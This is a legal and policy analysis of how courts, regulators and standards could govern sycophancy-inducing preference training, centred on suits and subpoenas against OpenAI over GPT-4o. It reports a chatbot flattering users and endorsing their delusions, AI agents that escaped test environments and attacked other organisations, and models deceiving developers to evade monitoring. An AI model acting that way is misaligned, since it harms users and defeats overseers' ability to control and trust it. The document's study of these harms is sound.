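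The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young people, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted AI policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answered that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

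OpenAI's recent improvements may make a court less willing to order changes, but they do not rule out penalties for past violations. By early December, the courts had had less than two months to consider the October suits.

A separate investigation may reveal more about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, how the company keeps users engaged, and sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

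*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a commentary by theinnovationattorney, argues that the attorneys general see the April update as a possible consumer protection violation, not just a lapse in quality. If the states obtain the reward weights and internal test results through the subpoena, they could write a much more precise unfairness claim than Florida's.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

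California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute. The "unfair" part could apply to training directly, but California courts disagree about how to define it in consumer cases. Some use a test like the FTC's, some weigh the harm against the company's reasons, and others require a connection to a specific public policy.

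A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Someone who bought a subscription after ChatGPT exaggerated their discovery could meet this requirement more easily than someone who suffered only distress. The plaintiff can ask for their money back and a court order, but not damages. Public prosecutors can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The woman suing over her former boyfriend's reports uses this law alongside her negligence and product claims. Bloomberg Government reports that she wants OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT and to prevent it from producing "diagnostic-style psychological analyses". OpenAI might achieve that with a filter. To reach the training, she could ask for an order requiring the company to measure and reduce the model's tendency to support users' delusions about other people.

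California's attorney general did not sign the December letter, and the state is not among the nine suing. OpenAI faces no government case of this kind from its home state, though private plaintiffs can sue under the same law.

### The FTC and attempts to limit the states

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and monitor their products after release. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could provide evidence about training, but the inquiry alone cannot force a company to change a model.

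The FTC has been less willing to use its unfairness authority against AI tools. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order unjustifiably burdened AI innovation. A sycophancy case would have stronger evidence of injury, since the Rytr complaint focused on what people might do with the tool. Still, the decision suggests that the FTC would want proof of actual or likely harm beyond a worrying design.

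The states can also seek penalties sooner than the FTC. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although it can seek large penalties if the company later violates an order. Florida can seek penalties for a first violation. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argued that other states could adapt Kentucky's claims to their own consumer, privacy and online safety laws, and that they would not wait for the federal government.

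The federal government has tried to restrict state action on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the proposal returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

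These efforts threaten statutes written for AI more than general consumer protection laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A requirement that a model stop endorsing false beliefs is also hard to describe as a requirement to alter truthful answers, since it would make the model more accurate. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, points out more broadly that existing laws have no exemption for AI. Unless Congress creates one, states can keep applying the same rules to chatbot companies as to other businesses.

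### Unfair practices in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. It also bans other practices that fall below professional standards and are likely to distort consumers' economic decisions. According to the European Commission's guidance, these decisions include continuing to use a service. A regulator could therefore argue that a company distorts such decisions by training a chatbot to flatter people into staying.

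The directive also takes into account the effect on groups whose age, mental infirmity or credulity makes them vulnerable in a way the company could foresee. This could help with a model that behaves well on average but encourages dangerous behaviour in a few people. But the directive mainly protects economic interests, so it is better suited to a misleading invitation to buy a subscription than to a psychotic episode. The Product Liability Directive covers the illness but not a purely financial loss.

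The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the end of that year. A rule against addictive design could cover rewards based on engagement or approval, if legislators define design broadly enough to include how a company trains a model. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a text before it could bind anyone.

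### Would penalties change the training?

Penalties can make a training method expensive without specifying what should replace it. Uthmeier has said the total could run to billions of dollars, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). At $10,000 per violation, reaching $1 billion would take 100,000 violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so the total depends heavily on whether a court counts each user, each misleading statement or each conversation as a violation.

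If violations were counted by user, the April update's short life would be less of an obstacle for a state than for private plaintiffs. Private plaintiffs need evidence that the update contributed to an injury, whereas a state could seek a penalty even if people were exposed to an unfair practice for only a few days. The state would still have to prove that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury and that OpenAI should have known it was unfair.

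A company facing large penalties would probably look for the cheapest way to avoid the next case. That might be an age check if the states' evidence is mostly about teenagers, or a new disclaimer if it is mostly about advertising. Penalties are more likely to change the training if the judgment identifies a training practice as the violation, because the company then knows that continuing the practice will cost more money.

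The August 2026 settlement with Meta shows how much the states can achieve together. Fortune reports that the $18 billion agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but nine are now suing OpenAI, so OpenAI faces less pressure to settle on similar terms unless more of the states behind the subpoena join the lawsuit.

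The Meta case took about three years. If a case against OpenAI takes as long, the company will have replaced the model named in the complaint several times. A settlement would therefore need to cover how OpenAI trains and tests future models, not just GPT-4o. A settlement could do this more easily than a judgment, because a company can agree to measures that a judge might hesitate to impose. But it would bind only the company that signed it. Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar protections, and OpenAI has called for rules that apply to everyone.

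### What could a court order a developer to do?

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can address the training directly, but it has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme because the order did not identify a particular act the company had to stop. An order telling OpenAI not to train sycophantic models would have the same weakness, since people can disagree about whether a reply is sycophantic.

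A better order would require the developer to test for certain behaviours before every release, such as agreeing with a user in a long conversation who wants to stop taking prescribed medicine. It could forbid a release if the new model did clearly worse than the previous one, and require the developer to keep its reward weights and test results. The developer could then choose whether to remove a reward signal, reduce its weight or correct the behaviour in another way. A judge would not have to design the training, and the tests would still catch a problem caused by an earlier training stage or by several reward signals together.

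A developer under such an order could train its model to pass the required tests without fixing the wider problem. An independent auditor could reduce this risk by keeping some test conversations secret and changing them over time. FTC privacy and security orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, so a long period of supervision would not be new. But an auditor who checked only the company's written policies would have missed the problem with the April update, because OpenAI's published rules already opposed sycophancy.

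The FTC has also made companies destroy models.

| Order | Conduct the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users of a photo app about facial recognition, and keeping photos after they deactivated their accounts | The photos of those users, face data used without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW International (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
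| Rite Aid (2023) | Using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | The images and any models or algorithms developed from them |

Without the orders against them, Everalbum and WW International would have kept the benefit of data they should not have used. Rite Aid's order went further and banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. All three companies agreed to their orders, which therefore do not establish how far a court could go against a developer that objected.

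Extending this remedy to a reward signal would require a different reason. OpenAI probably had the right to collect most of its users' thumbs-up ratings, so the objection is to what it taught the model with them. A state could argue that if the training was itself an unfair practice, OpenAI should not keep the resulting model. Rite Aid offers some support, because the FTC's unfairness claim there was about a dangerous use of technology. But the deletion requirement in that case still covered particular images and whatever the company had made from them.

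Claims over children's data are a more conventional route. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects information from children under 13 without the required consent and uses it to improve ChatGPT. If that information included ratings used to train a reward model, an order like the one against WW International could require OpenAI to delete the ratings, the reward model and perhaps the chatbot trained with it. This would remove a signal of user approval from training, but for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. OpenAI could then collect ratings only from adults and train the next model the same way.

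Deleting a whole model could also be out of proportion to the violation. Everalbum was a small company, whereas a leading chatbot is very expensive to develop and many people depend on it. A court could limit the order to the faulty reward model and the versions trained with it, so the developer could resume from an earlier saved copy. OpenAI reversed its April update within days, so an order to delete the faulty version would have done it little harm.

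An order to destroy GPT-4o might now achieve very little, because OpenAI has stopped offering the model in ChatGPT and destroying its files would not change the models that replaced it. If OpenAI trained any of those models on GPT-4o's answers, some of its behaviors could survive the deletion. The states would have to trace that influence or test the newer models directly. An order controlling OpenAI's next training run would probably protect more people than an order to destroy GPT-4o.

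## Can a regulator govern training directly?

A regulator can govern training before anyone is injured, but none of the main AI laws sets standards for reward signals. The EU makes developers document their training and manage its risks, China regulates training data, and most US statutes concern what a chatbot tells people.

US drug law goes further in controlling how companies work. Under the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Adulterated drugs and devices*, a drug is "adulterated", and so illegal to sell, if its maker's methods do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". Breaking any one of the detailed manufacturing rules is enough, according to a regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, so a drug can be adulterated even if the batch itself is sound. The Food and Drug Administration's *Import Alert 66-78* lists separate charges for drugs that appear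 to contain harmful impurities and drugs whose makers appear to have broken the manufacturing rules, and the agency can refuse a shipment on either ground. Refusing to let inspectors in is also an offence, under a provision reproduced by TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement.

Regulators control how products are made partly because tests of the finished product miss rare faults. If 1% of the tablets in a large batch are contaminated and an inspector tests 20, there is an 82% chance that all 20 will be clean. Chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model responds dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical conversations would miss the fault about 90% of the time. But if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, about 80,000 people a week would get a dangerous response. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on risky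 conversations, but they first have to work out which conversations are risky.

An equivalent for AI would need an agreed standard of good training practice, records of what the developer did, and inspectors with a right to see them. It would also need a rule making it unlawful to release a model trained in breach of the standard, even if the model proves harmless. In April 2025, such a standard might have required OpenAI to record the weight on each reward signal, test the combined update for sycophancy and investigate its testers' doubts. A regulator could then have penalised OpenAI for omitting the test, without waiting for an injury.

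Good manufacturing practice keeps each batch of a drug the same as a version that has usually been through clinical trials, but a new AI model has no approved original to match. A regulator would therefore need something like a clinical trial for models as well as manufacturing rules. The drug statute requires "current" good manufacturing practice, and that word is still worth copying because it lets the standard rise as industry practice improves, without a new statute.

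### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the release or use of AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

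Article 5 covers a distorting "effect" on behaviour, so a regulator dealing with a sycophantic model need not show that the developer wanted one. But it also uses the word "purposefully", so the developer could argue that its model picked up flattery by accident. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* makes that argument harder. It gives the example of a manipulative chatbot, whose provider should take proportionate measures before release, including "appropriate safe and ethical design". According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines also list companionship systems designed to make users more engaged among those unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that they do not manipulate or deceive. Article 5 therefore governs how the finished system behaves, and a developer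 can train for engagement if the result does not manipulate people.

Running an experiment also does not break Article 5. The Act excludes research, testing and development before release, and the guidelines accept that developers may try out techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes this exclusion as covering the training stage. That description is too broad for the Act as a whole, because a developer that releases a model has to account for how the model was trained.

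Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. The documentation, whose contents are listed in Annex XI, includes training methods, the reasons for key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A regulator could use that last phrase to ask whether a developer rewards users' approval, but the phrase is vague enough that the developer could answer "helpful, honest and safe responses" without mentioning any particular signal or its weight. The Commission could then ask for more detail. Even then, a developer that documented a reward for flattery would comply with Article 53, which requires an accurate description but doesn't limit what the developer may reward.

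Companies that build products on the model receive less information. The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists what they must receive, and it covers the training data but not what the model optimises for. A deployer could therefore get everything the Act entitles it to and still not know that its supplier rewards the model for winning approval.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. This duty could cover training decisions, but it is unclear whether sycophancy counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, which fits a flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. However, the risk must also be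 specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and sycophancy may not be, because much weaker models can flatter people too.

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assess harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That description fits election propaganda better than a chatbot that agrees too readily with individual users. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and could assess sycophancy as one of these. They can choose their remedies, so a company could filter the model's replies rather than change the reward signal used in training.

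### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict or withdraw them from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for poor documentation even if its model has hurt nobody, which resembles the drug rules.

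The AI Office also gained sole authority to supervise AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it, which helps when a harm comes partly from training and partly from a feature such as memory.

In its best-known inquiry, which concerns hacking, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

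The inquiry could still set a precedent for training. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the research exclusion covers those tests, it would probably also cover a training run with a dangerous reward signal until the developer released the model.

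GPT-4o largely escaped these rules. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT well before then.

### What do the chatbot statutes restrict?

Legislators can regulate how a developer trains a model, how the chatbot behaves, or what the company tells people. The table classifies each rule by its operative words.

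| Rule | Operative words | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" | Output, with some disclosure |
| California AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | "prioritizing validation"; "optimizing engagement" | Output, but hard to satisfy without changing training |
| Washington HB 2225, in force from January 2027 | "manipulative engagement techniques" | Output |
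| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | "knowingly train" | Training |
| Tennessee SB 1580, in force since July 2026 | "advertise or represent to the public" | Disclosure |
| China's measures, Article 8 | "Excessively catering to users" | Output |
| China's measures, Article 11 | "pre-training and optimization training" | Training data |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Disclosure |

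SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind children to take a break every three hours. A company can do both without retraining its model. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this.

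AB 1064 would have had more influence on training. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of the child's safety. A filter can catch a dangerous topic more easily than misplaced agreement, so many companies would have had to change the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its broad restrictions might effectively ban children from using the chatbots. His concern about the wording was reasonable, since almost any language model is capable of agreeing with a child who is wrong. Companies could more easily meet a limit on how often a model does this.

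Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect minors from techniques such as excessive praise intended to foster emotional attachment. This describes one kind of sycophancy quite well, but companies can choose whether to address it through training, instructions or filters.

### Tennessee's attempt to criminalise training

Tennessee's SB 1493 was the clearest attempt to regulate training in a US statute. Its companion bill, *House Bill 1455* (2026), would have made it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide, acting as a companion and providing emotional support. An injured person could have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. A court could also have ordered the developer to stop operating the system and retrain it.

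The offences were a poor match for the problem. The most serious prohibition would rarely have applied, because few developers knowingly train a chatbot to encourage suicide. But many train chatbots to respond supportively to people who are upset, and National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. The bill might also not have covered OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI knew that it was rewarding users' approval, but the bill did not list flattery, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that the company knew it was training the model to do something the bill did list.

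Tennessee's SB 1493 could have sent people to prison for training a chatbot to act as a therapist. On 23 April 2026 legislators replaced the whole bill with a study due by 31 January 2027 (FastDemocracy, *SB 1493*). *Research Plan* (2026), by TACIR, the state commission conducting the study, reports that only one chatbot bill passed that session without becoming a study. That law, SB 1580, regulates how companies market AI systems, barring them from advertising one as a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026).

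### China's rules on emotional AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates Article 8 as banning "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with other people, with the three elements joined by "and". On that reading, a provider breaks the rule only if its flattery also causes dependency and damages relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or", which would make excessive flattery unlawful by itself.

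Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, according to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This is close to a ban on a training objective, but a provider can reward approval in training without having any of those goals.

Article 11 deals with training itself, requiring providers to use lawful data, clean and label it, assess the safety of synthetic data, and use methods such as negative sampling, which teaches a model from examples of what to avoid. The article does not mention reward signals or the people who rate answers. Checking the data might not be enough, because in the experiment by Blank and colleagues, synthetic preference data that looked harmless made a model much more sycophantic.

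The draft measures might have affected the use of user ratings in training more than the final version does. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the draft required providers to get each user's separate consent before training on data from that user's interactions. That data could have included a thumbs-up, depending on how regulators defined it. The final version requires consent only for sensitive personal information.

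Providers must submit a safety assessment that covers how they handle training data, both before they launch a service and when it reaches a million registered users. The authorities can suspend a service, but the maximum fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. The measures exempt work assistants and question-answering services that do not provide continuing emotional interaction. A company whose chatbot encouraged a user's mathematical delusions, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, might claim that exemption.

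A company that offers a companion app may not have trained the model behind it. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures do not make clear enough whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help regulate training, because an app company cannot inspect data that its supplier keeps secret.

### Deceptive models and federal proposals

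California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the statute defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that misleads its users one at a time would not normally qualify. Reporting an incident might lead a developer to investigate its training, but SB 53 does not require the developer to change that training.

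Two federal proposals come closer to governing training directly. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make it a crime to design or develop a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encourages suicide. Recklessness would be easier to prove than the knowledge that Tennessee's bill required, especially if a developer had ignored its own test results. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. This is the US proposal most like drug inspection, but evaluators would still need a standard for judging a reward signal.

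### Objections to regulating methods

Rules about training methods go out of date quickly. TACIR notes that major developers release updated models at least every few months. If a legislature had banned unsafe "reward models" in 2022, developers could have moved to direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model. The EU partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to amend Annex XI as technology changes, without new legislation.

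Companies can also relabel what they do. Suppose a law bans training a model to maximise the length of conversations. A developer could train it on the answers users rate most "helpful", even if users tend to choose the ones that keep them talking. It could also use conversation length to choose the preferred answers in its training data, and then truthfully report that no reward signal measured engagement. A regulator would have to examine where the preferences came from.

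A ban could also remove a useful technique. Preference training reduced one kind of sycophancy in Tülu 3, and user ratings help OpenAI find real mistakes. A developer may even need deliberately sycophantic examples to teach a model what to avoid, and a law against training on such examples would prohibit this use.

These objections apply most strongly to bans on named techniques, and less to a duty to record every source of preferences, test each finished model for specified harms and resolve warnings before release. That duty would still apply if developers replaced reward models with something else. Under it, OpenAI could still have used thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, but could not lawfully have released the update without a sycophancy test. The main risk is that developers would produce the paperwork and change little else, so inspectors would need the expertise to question a test and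 the authority to delay a release.

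## What can technical standards contribute?

Technical standards can give courts, regulators and customers an agreed way to check how a developer trains a model. This would help with preference-based fine-tuning, because few judges or jurors know what doing it carefully involves. As of December 2026, the main AI standards mostly direct companies to keep records and set their own limits, and none appears to set a maximum level of sycophancy.

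A standards body publishes documents but cannot compensate an injured person or punish a company, so a standard has legal force only when a court, legislature, regulator or customer relies on it. For some standards, other firms certify that a company complies, but an injured person may not be able to sue the certifier successfully. In 1995 Britain's highest court held that a ship classification society that had passed a damaged ship as seaworthy owed no duty of care to the owners of the cargo that sank with it.

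### How does a standard gain legal force?

A court can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. A government station broadcast forecasts twice a day, and a crew with a working radio would have known to take shelter. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, still held the tugs liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice is usually good evidence of what is reasonable, but courts make the final decision.

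A developer that follows an industry standard has a good argument in court, but it can still lose. A plaintiff can also cite a voluntary standard that the developer ignored. Judge Learned Hand wrote that when some companies use a precaution and others do not, a court can at least say that the first group was right. If one laboratory routinely tests its models for sycophancy, that could count against a competitor that does not.

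The tugs had radios, but these belonged to the masters, did not work, and were not the owner's concern. OpenAI likewise had its own research on emotional reliance but left it out of its launch checks in April 2025. Hand also dismissed a federal statute on ships' radios as irrelevant because it dealt with transmitters for calling for help. Similarly, a developer sued over its model's flattery would gain little from having met a cybersecurity standard.

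Industry practice matters less under strict liability. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a case about a pickup truck without electronic stability control, the California Supreme Court let the jury hear that competitors did not include it as standard equipment either. The jury could use this evidence to judge whether the design balanced safety against cost and usefulness, but not to excuse Toyota because it had taken as much care as its competitors.

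A legislature can make a voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into a statute. In California, violating a safety statute can then create a presumption of negligence. SB 53 does less than this, since it requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards but lets them choose which ones.

Customers can also set standards by contract. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), suggests contracts that specify quality standards and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes. A hospital could require in its contract that a developer keep its model's rate of sycophancy below a set limit. If the developer broke the contract, the hospital could sue, but a patient who had not signed it often could not.

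According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows an officially listed AI standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the law presumes that it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC publish standards for this purpose, and the Commission reviews each one and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains that the current standards are for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, so an ordinary chatbot usually falls outside them. The Act also allows standards for general-purpose models, and one on preference training could eventually carry the same presumption. Even then, an injured person could argue that the chatbot was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

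A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a named standard. Texas has had one since January 2026, in a law that bans developing AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or a similar framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not affect private lawsuits.

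A safe harbour is only as effective as the standard it relies on. NIST wrote its guidance as a list of suggestions and stated that not all of them apply to every company. A developer could therefore document a dangerous reward signal, keep using it, and still reasonably claim substantial compliance.

### What do the existing standards cover?

Most AI standards are management-system standards, which set out how a company should organise its work. A test standard instead sets a result that the product must achieve. For example, a maker of fire doors can have an excellent procedure for checking them, but a buyer also wants to know that the door will hold back a fire for 30 minutes.

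NIST gives the most specific advice on training. It suggests that developers document a model's "optimization objectives", their "RLHF approaches" and the instructions they give to people who label data. It also suggests checking that each test measures what it is supposed to, and setting minimum thresholds for release, which each company chooses for itself. Its list of 12 risks does not include sycophancy. The closest is "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

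This guidance appeared nine months before the April 2025 update, so a plaintiff could use it to show that such record-keeping was already recognised practice. It would help the plaintiff less in challenging the decision to launch. NIST advises companies not to judge a system from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", which OpenAI could cite to justify trusting its A/B tests over its testers' impressions. But the plaintiff could reply that NIST also mentions "over reliance on quantitative metrics" as something to plan for.

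NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its testing methods may prove useful for other risks, but it has not prioritized testing whether models flatter users.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A certificate shows a customer that the developer has a system for managing risks, but not that any particular model passed a sycophancy test. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published standards from the same international committee and 48 in development. The drafts include texts on testing AI, on risks in generative AI and on "AI-enhanced nudging", which might eventually deal with sycophancy. None of the titles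 listed in the data sheet mentions reward signals or human feedback.

EN 18286, the first major AI Act standard from CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI (JTC 21), covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect on 14 October 2026 and calls it "harmonised". In June, before the standard was published, the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) described it as "Not Harmonized". The presumption of conformity depends on whether the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, so the label matters less.

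The committee's draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company could decide that its chatbot may endorse a dangerous delusion in 5% of tests, and the draft itself sets no limit that would rule this out. The draft also defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. The Product Liability Directive is stricter because its test is whether the most advanced accessible knowledge could have revealed the defect. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still be liable for a defect that researchers already knew how to find.

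Only one of these texts is known to address sycophancy by name: the *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It covers AI that imitates empathy and applies to general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant, agent or co-pilot, which would probably include ChatGPT. That breadth is sensible, since 78% of the 1,009 British teenagers in a survey of AI companion users used ChatGPT, according to *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026).

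Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* lists "sycophancy and engagement-driven flattery" among the subjects of the standard's 29 recommendations, and offers the standard to courts as evidence of reasonable design. Andrew McStay, the lab's director, chaired the group that wrote the standard, so the lab is not a neutral judge of it. The remedies McStay describes include explaining the limits of AI empathy to new users, repeating the explanation in long sessions, detecting early signs of dependency and directing distressed people to human help, all of which a company could do without changing the reward signal used in training.

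### Reward Reports

The best template for documenting preference training comes from a paper that predates ChatGPT, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022). The paper mainly concerns systems that learn from feedback as they operate, such as video recommenders and fleets of self-driving cars. Developers already had "datasheets" for describing data and "model cards" for describing finished models. The paper proposed a third document describing what the system is designed to optimise, which the developer would begin before release and keep updating.

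A Reward Report would state the system's goal, how the developer measures success, the details of the reward and the ways it might fail. It would also log changes and list the events that should trigger a review. The requirement most useful to a court is that designers record the reward metrics they considered and rejected. Gilbert and colleagues called the reports "design receipts" and argued that the reports would make harms more foreseeable, so it would be easier to decide whether a designer had been negligent.

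A report on the April 2025 update would have listed the thumbs-up signal, its purpose, its weight and any alternatives, such as using only thumbs-down ratings. It would also have needed an entry for possible failures, and flattery was the obvious candidate. A colleague reading that entry might then have asked to see the test for flattery.

Companies have a reason to avoid keeping such records, because a list of rejected alternatives is very useful to a plaintiff. The *Gilead* court had a similar worry about drug companies that study a backup drug. A lawyer might advise engineers to write down as little as possible, and a voluntary standard could not stop this. A compulsory standard would at least apply the same requirement to careful developers and their competitors, and it would give careful developers a way to prove that they had been careful.

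### What would a usable standard require?

A standard for preference training would need to cover both the training and the finished model. It could have five main requirements.

| Requirement | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Record the rewards | List every source of preferences, its purpose and its weight, including preferences used only to select training data |
| Check the raters | Include comparisons in which the user is wrong, and measure how often raters choose the reply that agrees |
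| Test without the disputed signal | Train a comparison version that lacks it, and run the same tests on both |
| Meet a threshold | Stay below a stated rate of harmful agreement |
| Keep checkpoints | Save the model before and after each stage of training, with the data and reward models |

The check on raters takes fairly little work. With 1,000 comparisons, a developer could measure the share of raters who favour agreement to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a 60% preference for agreement, which strong optimisation can turn into near-constant agreement by the model. Thumbs-up data comes from ordinary users rating whatever answers they receive, so the developer would instead have experts review a sample of the rated conversations.

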